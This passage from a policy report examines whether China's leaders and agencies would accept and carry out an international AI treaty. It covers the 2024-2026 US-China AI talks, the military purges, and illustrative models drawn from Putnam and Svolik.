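Leaders who want to build general AI should find it easier to imagine what losing that race would mean. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, Matthew Johnson argues that China's leaders do want to build it. A 2017 national plan already listed research on general AI models. In 2020 the city of Beijing, with support from two ministries, founded an institute for general AI, and in 2023 it announced measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". At the Politburo session in April 2025, Xi told his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Johnson regards frontier research and wide use of AI as two parts of one strategy, in which use brings in money and legitimacy and research could give the party its own AI, which foreigners couldn't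 withhold.

Johnson's case is strongest for the cities and institutes that name general AI as a goal. For the central government he relies more on interpretation. He treats Xi's words in 2025 as a tacit endorsement, and he calls the goals of the 2025 AI Plus plan "AGI-linked", which is a weaker claim than saying the plan orders AGI to be built. The Chinese term for general AI is also ambiguous, because it can mean AI as capable as a person or merely a general-purpose system such as a chatbot. One of his examples is a contest for applications of general AI in Inner Mongolia, which drew more than 120 companies, most of them presumably not trying to build AI that capable.

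Arcesati, who works at MERICS, a German institute for research on China, reads the same policies differently. She contrasts American spending on superintelligence with China's focus on using AI in particular industries. Under AI Plus, AI devices, agents and applications are supposed to reach 70 percent of the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. She treats these targets as signals to officials about where to direct their efforts. Before the legislature was due to adopt the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026, she expected AI to appear throughout it, as a tool for manufacturing and a remedy for problems such as an ageing population. The party's proposals for the plan also called for China to "lead a paradigm shift in scientific research with AI". Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress broadly supported her reading.

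The two sides disagree more about Beijing's priorities than about its actions. Beijing funds frontier research and sets numerical targets for AI use. If it believed general AI would decide everything within five years, it would probably have put the research first and bought the H200 chips. So for now, Arcesati's reading fits Beijing's behaviour better. Johnson may still be right about the longer term, and priorities could change quickly after a breakthrough.

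On either reading, it would be hard to persuade China's leaders to accept Plan A. If they badly want general AI, they would understand the danger of losing but would hate to accept a ceiling. Leaders who mainly want better factories could live with a ceiling, but would wonder why they should let in foreign inspectors to enforce a limit on something they were not trying to build.

### Slowing down without a treaty

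Ngo thinks rulers who don't sign a treaty may be able to develop AI slowly instead of racing. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both the United States and China well before superintelligence arrives, which would make both governments cautious. In the United States, he expects conflict between Republicans and Democrats, who each fear that the other side will control the technology. In China, the conflict would be between the party and the population. AI could strengthen the party through surveillance and censorship, but it could also give ordinary people new ways to express discontent. He thinks China's leaders would probably go slowly because they care so much about stability.

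The AI Futures Project paid Ngo to criticise drafts of *AI 2040* and then to write up his remaining objections. He warns readers not to treat him as fully unbiased, though the project did not review his text before he published it. If the payment biased him, it probably made him too kind to the scenario rather than too harsh.

Ngo supports his argument with the Cold War, when Americans were preoccupied with civil rights and Vietnam and raced hardest in the fairly isolated field of space. This picture is selective, because the two superpowers also had some 60,000 nuclear warheads between them by the mid-1980s, and domestic troubles had not stopped either from building them. Ngo's warning that expecting a race can help to cause one is more convincing. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces, because an attack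 seemed logically necessary, yet the two countries avoided war.

China's present policies do not look like the start of an AI slowdown. Mass unemployment is one of the most likely causes of the unrest Ngo has in mind, yet under AI Plus, officials are supposed to put AI into almost every workplace. Arcesati notes that officials have only slowly begun to debate the danger to jobs. The party might change course after the first large protests, or it might increase surveillance instead.

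If China can slow down alone, its leaders will sign a treaty only if they prefer it to both slowing down alone and racing. The table shows what each choice might be worth to the ruling elite, in the same invented units as before. Signing gives the elite a 60 percent chance of keeping power in a richer country. Racing causes unrest, which cuts its chance of staying in power to 80 percent, while slowing down leaves that chance at 95 percent. If the United States slows down, China's chance of losing to it is 10 percent if China races and 2 percent if China slows down. If the United States does not slow down, those chances are 50 and 60 percent.

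| China's choice | The US slows down too | The US keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the treaty | 9 | 9 |
| Race | 7.2 | 4 |
| Slow down alone | 9.3 | 3.8 |

An elite that trusted the Americans to slow down would slow down too, without signing the treaty or admitting its inspectors, but it would need to be about 94 percent sure that they would. This third path matters much more to an elite that expects the treaty to endanger its rule. If signing left it only a 30 percent chance of keeping power, the treaty would be worth 4.5, and a 13 percent chance of an American slowdown would be enough to make it refuse.

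The hope that each country will limit advanced AI on its own could weaken Beijing's interest in a treaty, especially among those who like the treaty least. Little in 2026 would have encouraged that hope. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September Trump said of regulating advanced AI that he would "leave it exactly where it is".

### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

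The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the talks achieved little because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. Xi and Biden reached their agreement on nuclear weapons that November, but the second round of AI talks never took place.

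Trump and Xi revived the subject in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent more specifically described a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. He also said that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Chinese state media and commentators, whom Asia Times summarised in July, said instead that Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the advantage. Each side attributed the other's interest to weakness. Similarly, Kokotajlo says that the party falling behind has more reason to want a deal.

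By September, trade negotiators had taken over the AI talks from the diplomats. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team that met Bessent in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a report about trade that mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

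Both governments announced two results of Xi's visit to Washington later that week: a regular dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House reported an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence" in its bulletin *Urgent* (2026). Neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough for a warning. As of 17 November, the next round had not yet taken place and it was still unclear who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

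Two days later the leaders met again in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global rules. Bessent then said in a television interview that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne reports that he first said this covered "any military decisions" and later only a "major military operation", a difference that would matter a great deal to an army with thousands of drones.

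### Preference and positioning

China loses very little by calling for restraint while the American president refuses it. Xi can appear responsible to the world without showing what he would give up. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) interprets the 2025 Action Plan, and the world AI organisation that Li proposed with it, as a bid to write global rules that favour state control. China prefers the United Nations partly because it thinks it can increasingly get its way there. A country that trails in AI also gains from slowing the leader, whatever it thinks about the danger.

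What leaders tell their own officials is better evidence. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo both to win the advantage in AI and to prepare for its risks. State media published a summary, so his remarks were not private, but they were instructions that officials would have to follow. His warnings about risk appear there too, so they are probably more than a show for foreigners. Technical work also suggests this. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and that a founder of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's.

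The choice of He Lifeng suggests that Beijing now treats the subject as more important, since he is a vice-premier and a member of the Politburo, far senior to the official who went to Geneva. But he also negotiates over tariffs, and the academics at Fudan University expect the dialogue to lean towards trade and export controls under the new arrangement. They also see the trade teams as a steady channel in which the two sides meet often. China went to Geneva hoping to end chip controls, and it may still hope to do so now that it has a better negotiator.

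Nothing China has agreed to would reduce its rulers' control at home. They have promised to hold talks, give warnings and keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. The evidence suggests that they take accidents and misuse seriously and would like the United States to slow down, but it does not show that they expect to lose power without a treaty. An offer to let foreign experts test a Chinese model before its release would reveal more about their expectations than another speech, because some official in Beijing would have to give something up.

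## Who in China would decide, and who could obstruct?

Xi Jinping could probably commit China to an AI treaty over the objections of everyone below him, but he would need thousands of officials, military officers and company managers to carry it out. They would have to declare their chips, open their buildings and stop projects they had spent years on, and some could comply slowly or badly. Almost nobody in China has publicly taken a position on a deal like Plan A, so outsiders have to infer each group's preferences from its job, budget and past behaviour.

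### The route to ratification

China's negotiators would first need a mandate, which for a deal as large as Plan A would almost certainly come from the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven men at the top of the party. Xi filled it with allies in 2022, and outsiders know of no case in which its members have outvoted him. The question would probably reach the committee through one of the party's central commissions, which bring together the heads of agencies that would otherwise argue. Xi chairs the commissions on foreign affairs and cyberspace, and the party added one on science and technology in 2023. An AI treaty would concern all three, and it is unclear which would lead.

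Ministries would draft the treaty. By law, the State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties, the foreign ministry manages the process, and other departments can negotiate in their own fields. Diplomats might write a clause on inspecting data centres, send it to the industry ministry for a definition of "data centre", and get it back with an exemption for the army.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a group of some 170 legislators who meet about every two months, then votes on ratification. Plan A would probably need their vote, because treaties that conflict with Chinese laws require it and admitting foreign inspectors would conflict with the laws on state secrets. The legislators are very unlikely to stop anything Xi wants. They have occasionally resisted economic measures. In April 1999, for example, an amendment to introduce a fuel tax failed by one vote,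 though it passed six months later.

Delay is more likely before a vote. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) reports that the State Council planned in both 2023 and 2024 to send the legislators a draft AI law, but more pressing economic problems took priority. Xi could also sign a treaty, leave it unratified for years by not scheduling a vote, and blame the delay on the lack of a vote.

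### How agencies wear a policy down

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how the government made decisions about oil, coal and dams. They found that many ministries and provinces had the same rank, so none could give orders to another. A large project needed the consent of several of them, and each asked for something in return, so the result was often weaker than the leaders had intended, or different from what they had intended. Their account became known as fragmented authoritarianism, meaning that a single party rules but its authority below the top is split among many bodies.

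The Three Gorges Dam was one of their cases. In 1984 the government approved a plan to hold the reservoir's water at 150 metres above sea level. The city of Chongqing, far upstream, lobbied for a higher level so that large ships could reach its port, even though this would flood more land and displace more people. The final level was 175 metres.

China's rules for chatbots may have changed in a similar way. In April 2023 the internet regulator published a strict draft that would have made companies responsible for the truth of their training data. In July, seven agencies, including the planning commission and the science ministry, issued a final version that only told companies to take steps to make the data more accurate. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that the final rules put equal emphasis on development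 and security. The softening looks like the result of bargaining, but leaders worried about the economy may have ordered it.

Fragmented authoritarianism describes China less accurately under Xi. In 2018 he turned the party's informal groups on foreign affairs and cyberspace into permanent commissions, which can settle disputes that ministries used to prolong. Officials who resist him also risk prison. The theory may never have applied as well to security policy anyway, because Lieberthal and Oksenberg drew their evidence from energy projects, where every agency had money to bargain over.

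But Qiao-Franco and van Beek call Chinese AI policymaking "highly contested" and note that Xi is not involved in its daily work. Centralisation probably matters most for the decision to sign. An agency that would not dare to oppose Xi on that decision could still help write the annex that lists which buildings count as data centres.

### What the civilian agencies could gain or lose

The gains and losses in the table are inferences from what each body does. None of these bodies is known to have commented on Plan A.

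| Body | Its powers | Possible gain | Possible loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security services | Policing and counter-espionage | More AI use in places they can monitor | Secrecy of their own systems | The police ministry co-signed the 2023 chatbot rules, and the state security ministry regularly warns the public about foreign spies |
| Internet regulator | Censorship and approval of public chatbots | Fewer downloadable models beyond its reach | Influence, if a new treaty agency takes over | It drafted the 2023 rules |
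| Industry ministry and planning commission | Industrial policy and approval of large projects | Licences for chips and robots to hand out | Freedom to expand chip production | Self-reliance in chips is one of Beijing's main goals |
| Foreign ministry | Management of treaties | A larger role and more prestige | Very little | It led the 2024 talks in Geneva, but trade officials have since taken over |
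| Provincial governments | Land, subsidies and local enforcement | Special economic zones | Control of data centres they helped pay for | Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen have AI policies of their own |

The foreign ministry has the least to lose from a treaty, but it is also one of the weakest bodies involved. Foreign negotiators might therefore meet their most sympathetic listeners first and overestimate support for a treaty.

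The security services could obstruct a treaty without disobeying orders. Since 2023 China's counter-espionage law has covered any documents or data that bear on national security. An engineer in Guizhou who explained a server log to an American inspector might reasonably worry that the police would question him about it five years later. If he said as little as possible, the inspection could fail without an order from Beijing. Xi could declare such conversations legal, but that would reassure the engineer only if he expected the next leader to keep them legal.

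Provincial officials have a different reason to be evasive. Their careers have long depended on the growth they report. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning, in the north-east, admitted that the province had faked its fiscal figures for several years. The central government might likewise fail to get an honest count of chips, particularly from a city that had borrowed heavily to buy them.

### How the state steers AI companies

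Private companies do much of the work on AI in China, and the state owns little of them. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, examined fifteen firms that the science ministry had named national AI champions. In December 2024, state bodies held an average of 6.17 percent of their shares. The camera maker Hikvision, which was 41.6 percent state-owned, accounts for nearly half of that average. Ten of the fifteen, including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, had no state shareholders.

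Small state shareholdings can bring influence over a company. When the state-owned phone company China Mobile agreed to buy shares in iFlytek, which makes speech software, iFlytek set up a strategy committee with a seat for a director chosen by China Mobile. A "golden share" of about 1 percent can let its holder veto investments and senior appointments. A fund controlled by the internet regulator has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent.

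According to Cheng and Lim, local governments rely heavily on financial incentives to regulate companies. They offer subsidies, tax relief and land to companies that follow national priorities, and they relax enforcement in fields they want to grow. The companies in turn help to shape the rules. The state also restricts what its suppliers may do with government data, so many train their products on public, synthetic or in-house data instead. This casts some doubt on the common claim that Chinese AI firms owe their progress to unlimited access to police records.

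Cheng and Lim conclude that the relationship is collaborative and not necessarily autocratic. But the ministry chose its champions between 2017 and 2019, so the list leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have since built some of China's best models. Companies may also cooperate partly because every founder knows about the state's harsher methods. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang 2026) describes how the authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to the American company Meta. The authorities then blocked the sale.

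A government that can do this does not need to own shares in a company to impose a treaty on it. Under Plan A, the companies would lose their new open-weight models but get their American rivals' research. Those that objected would probably not say so in public, and would be more likely to ask a friendly city government for an exemption.

### How scientists got a hearing

The people in China most likely to argue for a treaty belong to a small group of scientists and former officials, many of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Singer and colleagues describe four of them. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has praised him in a public letter. Xue Lan advises the State Council, Fu Ying used to be a vice foreign minister, and Zeng Yi has briefed the UN Security Council. In 2024 Yao told a conference in Shanghai that if people do nothing about AI,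 "we are going to be eliminated".

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and the group wanted a Chinese counterpart. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some people took as a sign that top leaders supported the idea. Several organisations in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. In February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared at a summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose a winner. This compromise fits Lieberthal and Oksenberg's account of Chinese policymaking as bargaining between agencies.

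The association mainly represents China abroad. As of June 2025 it did not seem to have its own staff or budget, and its website was only in English. Its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to take part in international discussions, and they say its members' views are a minority position in China. They also see signs of influence, such as Xi's warnings about AI at the Politburo's study session in April 2025. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed safety commitments that an industry alliance published under the industry ministry's guidance.

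A treaty would probably bring these advisers money and status, because someone would have to train Chinese inspectors and decide which AI abilities are too dangerous. But they have no formal power over the decision, and leaders can stop listening to them. Their foreign contacts help them now but could bring them under suspicion if relations with the United States got worse.

### No lobby outside the state

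American AI policy involves courts, companies, journalists, unions and campaigners, who often want different things. Wang argues that China has no such independent pressure groups. Experts may give advice and citizens may complain online, but only within limits the state sets. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned about a planned national system of online identification. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

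In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Wang warns against taking this enthusiasm at face value, because censors remove much of the criticism. She concedes that people can discuss scams and job losses, especially if they present these problems as matters of responsible government. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not fire a man because AI had taken over his job.

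Wang expects Beijing to come to any talks with a more unified position than Washington. This is consistent with the quarrels Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe if most of them take place inside the state and are settled before talks begin. The lack of independent groups would make a treaty easier to sign, because no newspaper could campaign against letting Americans into Chinese data centres. It would also make the treaty harder to verify. A reporter or disgruntled employee might expose a data centre hidden by an American company, but this is less likely in China, so foreign inspectors there would have to rely much more on their own equipment.

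### The army after the purges

China's army takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and civilian ministries have little say over it. Many scholars assume a tacit bargain in which the party leaves military matters to the generals in exchange for their loyalty. Saunders (2026), in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, writes that Xi claimed the right to make every military decision but in practice still respected many of the army's interests. Plan A would greatly strain this bargain, because American inspectors might see computers that China's own industry minister is not allowed to visit. The army therefore probably has more to lose than any other group.

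It is less clear whether anyone in the military could still obstruct a treaty. In October 2025 the party expelled General He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Admiral Miao Hua, who had run the commission's political work. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. Zhang's and Xi's fathers had been close, and analysts had long considered Zhang to be Xi's main ally in the army. In September the Politburo approved the expulsion of Zhang and Liu for forming cliques, being disloyal and taking bribes, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

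The seven-member commission now consists of only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, whose speciality is discipline. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that the party promoted him to the Politburo in October. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, an essay collection from an American think tank, counts 101 senior officers who have lost their posts or disappeared since 2022. The purges have affected about 52 percent of the army's roughly 176 top positions. Only 36 of the 101 cases are official, and CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* infers the rest largely from officers missing meetings they should have attended.

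Civilian officials have been purged too. The Week's opinion article *The purge of Ma Xingrui and its political implications* (2026) links the expulsion of Ma, a Politburo member and former rocket scientist, to corruption in the army's missile force.

Officers who have just seen their superiors disappear are unlikely to organise against a treaty, but they might still wreck it by hiding bad news. Thomas Christensen, one of the CSIS contributors, expects newly promoted officers to tell Xi only good news. An officer who was supposed to declare 40,000 chips but could find only 31,000 in his records might report 40,000 anyway, and an American inspector would discover the difference before Xi did.

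### Strength or insecurity

Many analysts see the purges as a sign of Xi's strength. Diplomats and scholars interviewed for The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) thought the purges had probably tightened his grip on the army, even if they made it less ready for war. James Char, a scholar in Singapore, added that whoever controls the army controls the party. Semafor's *Xi is purging. Is this Stalinism?* dismisses rumours of a coup, since the generals did not resist and there is no sign of rebellion in the ranks.

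But Xi had promoted many of these men himself, including He Weidong as recently as 2022. If he keeps finding traitors among his own appointees, he may be bad at choosing people or afraid of them. Jonathan Czin, who used to work on China at the White House, wondered whether the purges show cold rationality or growing paranoia. Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, finds some truth in both views. Xi can remove powerful subordinates, but he has to keep doing it because the military bureaucracy ignored his earlier orders to behave more professionally.

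Experts also disagree about Xi's motives. The Diplomat (2025) read the October 2025 purge as Zhang Youxia's victory in a power struggle with He Weidong and Miao Hua. Three months later Zhang was himself under investigation, so either he had been weaker than he looked or Xi had let one faction destroy another before turning on the winner. Wuthnow examined the officers' biographies and found more support for an anti-corruption campaign than for factional explanations. Christensen calls the corruption charge against Zhang a red herring because, in his view, everyone near the top of the army has given, taken or ignored bribes.

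If Xi is secure, he could sign a treaty and ignore his generals' complaints. If he is insecure, he might welcome inspectors because they would count the army's chips for him, or he might refuse because his rivals could easily attack him for letting Americans into military buildings. Foreign governments cannot tell from the purges alone whether he is secure, since he would have removed Zhang either way.

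### No heir before the 2027 congress

The party will hold its next congress in late 2027, and most observers expect it to give Xi a fourth five-year term. *Xi Jinping prepara el seu quart mandat sense successor* (2026), a report by the Spanish regional broadcaster À Punt, notes that he has no successor in sight and many vacant posts around him. Char does not expect him to fill the military commission before the congress.

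The Central Committee, which some political scientists treat as the leader's winning coalition, has also shrunk. The party chose 205 full members in 2022, but only 162 attended the October 2026 meeting, according to People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Illness and death explain some of the absences, but *Xi purga a 33 miembros del Partido Comunista de China* (Samhan, 2026) reported 33 expulsions at the time of the meeting.

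With a year of appointments ahead, ambitious officials have strong reason to avoid supporting something as risky as foreign inspections unless Xi supports it first. After the congress, he would have a newly chosen leadership and less need to reward anyone, so 2028 might be a better time to approach him than 2027. This is a guess based on the timing of the congress, since nobody outside his circle knows how he plans his decisions.

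The lack of an heir would matter more once a treaty was in force. The Jamestown Foundation's *Late Stalinism in Beijing* sees no visible sign that Xi's authority has weakened, but argues that a system so dependent on one man's orders suffers for it later. If the two countries signed Plan A in 2029, it would have to survive the party congresses of 2032 and 2037. Officials required to declare their chips would not know who would be judging them by then, and those who expected the next leader to abandon the treaty would have a reason to leave some undeclared.

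## How can struggles inside the leadership be modelled and checked?

A model can show how much it matters for a treaty whether Xi purges his generals from strength or from fear, and which facts would help to find out, but it can't settle the question. The political scientist Robert Putnam studied what negotiators can get accepted at home, and Milan Svolik studied how allies restrain a dictator. Three economists estimated how factions in the Chinese Communist Party help their members to rise. None of them was writing about AI, so the treaty examples below apply their work to it with invented numbers.

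### What a leader can get accepted at home

At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to stop holding down domestic oil prices. Both kept their promises. Putnam (1988) argued in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* that a powerful minority inside each government had already wanted what the foreigners were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus even though he resisted it in public, and foreign pressure let him adopt a policy he would have struggled to push through on his own.

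Putnam describes international negotiations as a two-level game. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other. At Level II, each has to win over people at home, who may be legislators, ministries, unions or generals. He calls this second step ratification, whether or not anyone votes. In 1930, for example, Japan's armed forces had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

A country's win-set is the set of agreements between governments (Level I) that would get enough support at home (Level II) in a yes-or-no decision. People at home can only compare an agreement with having no agreement, because any change they made would have to go back to the other government. Those who would lose little without a deal are therefore the hardest to satisfy, and the more powerful they are, the smaller the win-set.

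Suppose the United States and China are bargaining over how much of the Chinese army's computing power foreign inspectors may see. The Americans want to see as much as possible and would refuse anything below 30 percent. If China's leader could win approval at home for up to 60 percent, the two sides could agree on any figure from 30 to 60. If the army could block anything above 40, they could agree only on a figure from 30 to 40, and the Americans could no longer hold out for 55. If the army could block anything above 20, no deal would be possible.

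A small win-set can therefore get a country better terms, unless it is so small that it prevents agreement. American negotiators have often used this. In the 1970s talks over the Panama Canal, they warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the result. Xi's diplomats have no equivalent of the Senate to cite, and Putnam thought that an entrenched dictatorship would find it harder than a democracy to claim that domestic pressure ruled out a bad deal. If a Chinese negotiator said the generals would never accept 50 percent, the other side might reply that Xi had just removed most of them.

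The Americans would have to worry about whether Xi could make his own side comply with a treaty. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its promise because it gains from it, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get its own side to comply. If officers hid chips from Xi, the defection would be involuntary, but a government that had cheated on purpose would also blame its officers. Americans who feared either possibility would ask in advance for more inspections, which would make it harder to persuade the army to accept the treaty.

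Divisions at home can also make a deal easier. A hypothetical treaty could come in two versions. Version A keeps the army's data centres closed but limits how many chips industry may buy, while version B opens the data centres but doesn't limit chip purchases. In this example, the army's supporters hold 45 percent of the influence in Beijing and would accept only A. Industry's supporters also hold 45 percent and would accept only B. The remaining 10 percent would accept either. Both versions then have 55 percent support, so foreigners have two treaties to choose from. If the army's supporters held 90 percent, only A would pass. The arithmetic comes from Putnam, who did not apply it to China. He concluded that a divided government may find it easier to reach agreements abroad than a united one.

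His method requires measuring different kinds of power on a single scale, and nobody outside the leadership in Beijing knows how a general's influence compares with a ministry's. Even democracies are bad at judging each other's politics. Putnam reports that the negotiators in Bonn were usually wrong about what was happening inside the other governments, although they could all read each other's newspapers. A negotiator can sometimes learn more by talking to domestic groups on the other side, as the International Monetary Fund's negotiator did in Italy in 1977 by consulting the unions and left-wing parties. This would be harder in China, where generals who were approached by an American about inspections would probably lose their careers.

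In Putnam's model, the chief negotiator can also veto a deal. In 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the American Senate would have ratified the Treaty of Versailles with some reservations that Britain and France could have accepted, but President Woodrow Wilson refused them. Xi's veto is surely stronger than Wilson's, but it is uncertain whether anyone else in China has one.

### How dictators fall

Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) starts from the commitment problem between a dictator and the allies who help him rule. If he takes more power than agreed, his allies can stop him only by threatening to replace him. He may not believe the threat, and if they try to replace him and fail, they will probably die or go to prison.

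One dataset covers 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 in ways their constitutions did not provide for. It records how 303 of them fell.

| How they fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, even if no soldier took part. By this definition, Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues carried out a coup when they replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The table leaves out dictators who died in office or stepped down according to the rules. Those dictators make up roughly a third of the total, so insiders removed a little under half of all dictators.

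Since the Cold War, coups have accounted for a smaller share of dictators' falls and popular revolts for a larger one, as Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. A Chinese leader considering a treaty therefore has reason to worry about revolt by groups such as unemployed graduates, as well as about his colleagues.

### When allies can no longer threaten the leader

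A dictator who takes a lot of power at once may provoke a rebellion, but he can often get away with taking it gradually. Suppose his allies' position is worth 10 to them. A rebellion has a 60 percent chance of success and would gain them 12 if it works and nothing if it fails, so it is worth 7.2. If the leader cuts their position to 8, they accept. But they are now weaker, and their next rebellion would have only a 50 percent chance of success, which makes it worth 6. He can then cut their position to 6.5. If he had gone straight from 10 to 6.5, they would have rebelled, because a rebellion was then still worth 7.2.

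Most leaders do not get very far with this, because they misjudge how much their allies will tolerate. Svolik therefore expects few of them to become what he calls established autocrats, whom no ally can credibly threaten. In a contested autocracy, allies can still restrain the leader, though imperfectly. His Chinese example is Mao, who considered other leaders' interests before 1958 and later overrode them. Established autocrats tend to hold power for a long time and to lose it for reasons that have little to do with their inner circle. Stalin had a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi.

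Regular meetings and clear rules can help a leader's allies notice when he is taking more than his share of power. Svolik's 2012 book used China as an example, citing its Politburo Standing Committee and orderly changes of leadership. Xi took over that year and has since abolished the two-term limit for the presidency and named no successor, so the example now better describes how China was governed before him.

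If Xi is an established autocrat, it makes sense to model the decision to sign as his alone. He would not need to compensate his generals for accepting a treaty, but the commitment problem would be at its worst, since they could not punish him for breaking a promise. He could also ignore anyone who thought the treaty was a mistake. Uncertainty would be greatest when he died or became too ill to rule, since his successor would probably start as one leader among several.

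### A leader and a losing bloc

The earlier condition for the elite as a whole used a single probability of keeping power for all its members, so it cannot show what happens when the leader would gain from a treaty and some of the people around him would lose.

Suppose signing is worth 12 to the leader and not signing is worth 10. If he signs, a bloc that would lose from the treaty, such as a group of commanders, may overthrow him and leave him with nothing. If the risk of this is *r*, signing is worth 12 × (1 − *r*), so he signs only if *r* is below about 17 percent. At a risk of 25 percent, signing is worth 9, so he refuses.

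A side payment could change his mind. If it costs him 1 and cuts the risk to 5 percent, the treaty is worth 11 × 0.95, or 10.45, and he signs. He would pay up to almost 1.5 for the same reduction in risk.

The payment might work because it would make the treaty better for the bloc than a coup. The bloc's position is worth 5 today and would be worth 2 under the treaty. A coup has a one in four chance of winning a prize of 10 and yields nothing if it fails, so it is worth 2.5. The bloc therefore has no reason to attack the leader today, but it would attack if he signed without paying. A payment worth 1 would raise the value of its position under the treaty to 3, above that of a coup. The remaining 5 percent is the chance that some officers miscalculate.

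The bloc also has to believe that the leader will keep paying. If it thinks the chance of that is below one half, the payment adds less than 0.5 to its position, and a coup is still the better choice. After the recent purges, a general might well think the chance is that low.

### A treaty as a weapon against rivals

So far we have assumed that the leader is completely safe if he doesn't sign. If the bloc already threatens him, he may want the treaty because it harms the bloc.

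Suppose the ruler's commanders have a 30 percent chance of overthrowing him even without a treaty. Not signing is then worth 10 × 0.7, or 7, to him instead of 10. A bad treaty would be worth only 9 to him if he stayed in power, but its inspectors would tell him how many chips each commander controls and what they are for, which would cut the risk of a coup to 10 percent. Signing is therefore worth 9 × 0.9, or 8.1, so he signs.

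| Case | Value if he keeps power | Risk of overthrow | Worth to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty, harmless bloc | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Treaty, bloc resists | 12 | 25% | 9 |
| Treaty with a side payment | 11 | 5% | 10.45 |
| No treaty, dangerous bloc | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| Bad treaty that weakens the dangerous bloc | 9 | 10% | 8.1 |

Putnam noticed that leaders in democracies also use international agreements to shift the balance of power at home. In 1974 and 1977, Italian conservatives used the International Monetary Fund's demands to push through policies they already wanted. A Chinese leader could likewise tell his generals that the Americans insisted on counting China's AI chips.

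The generals would expect the treaty to weaken them, and they would be strongest before the inspectors arrived. If announcing the treaty created an extra coup risk of more than about 14 percent, the leader would be better off not signing. A cautious leader might therefore remove the most dangerous commanders before negotiating. Xi has removed many commanders, but if he has now dealt with the danger, he no longer needs a treaty for that purpose.

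Foreign negotiators could easily misread a leader with such motives. If they think he signed because he fears superintelligence, they will expect him to keep the treaty as long as the danger lasts, but he may lose interest as soon as his rivals are gone.

### Which groups act together?

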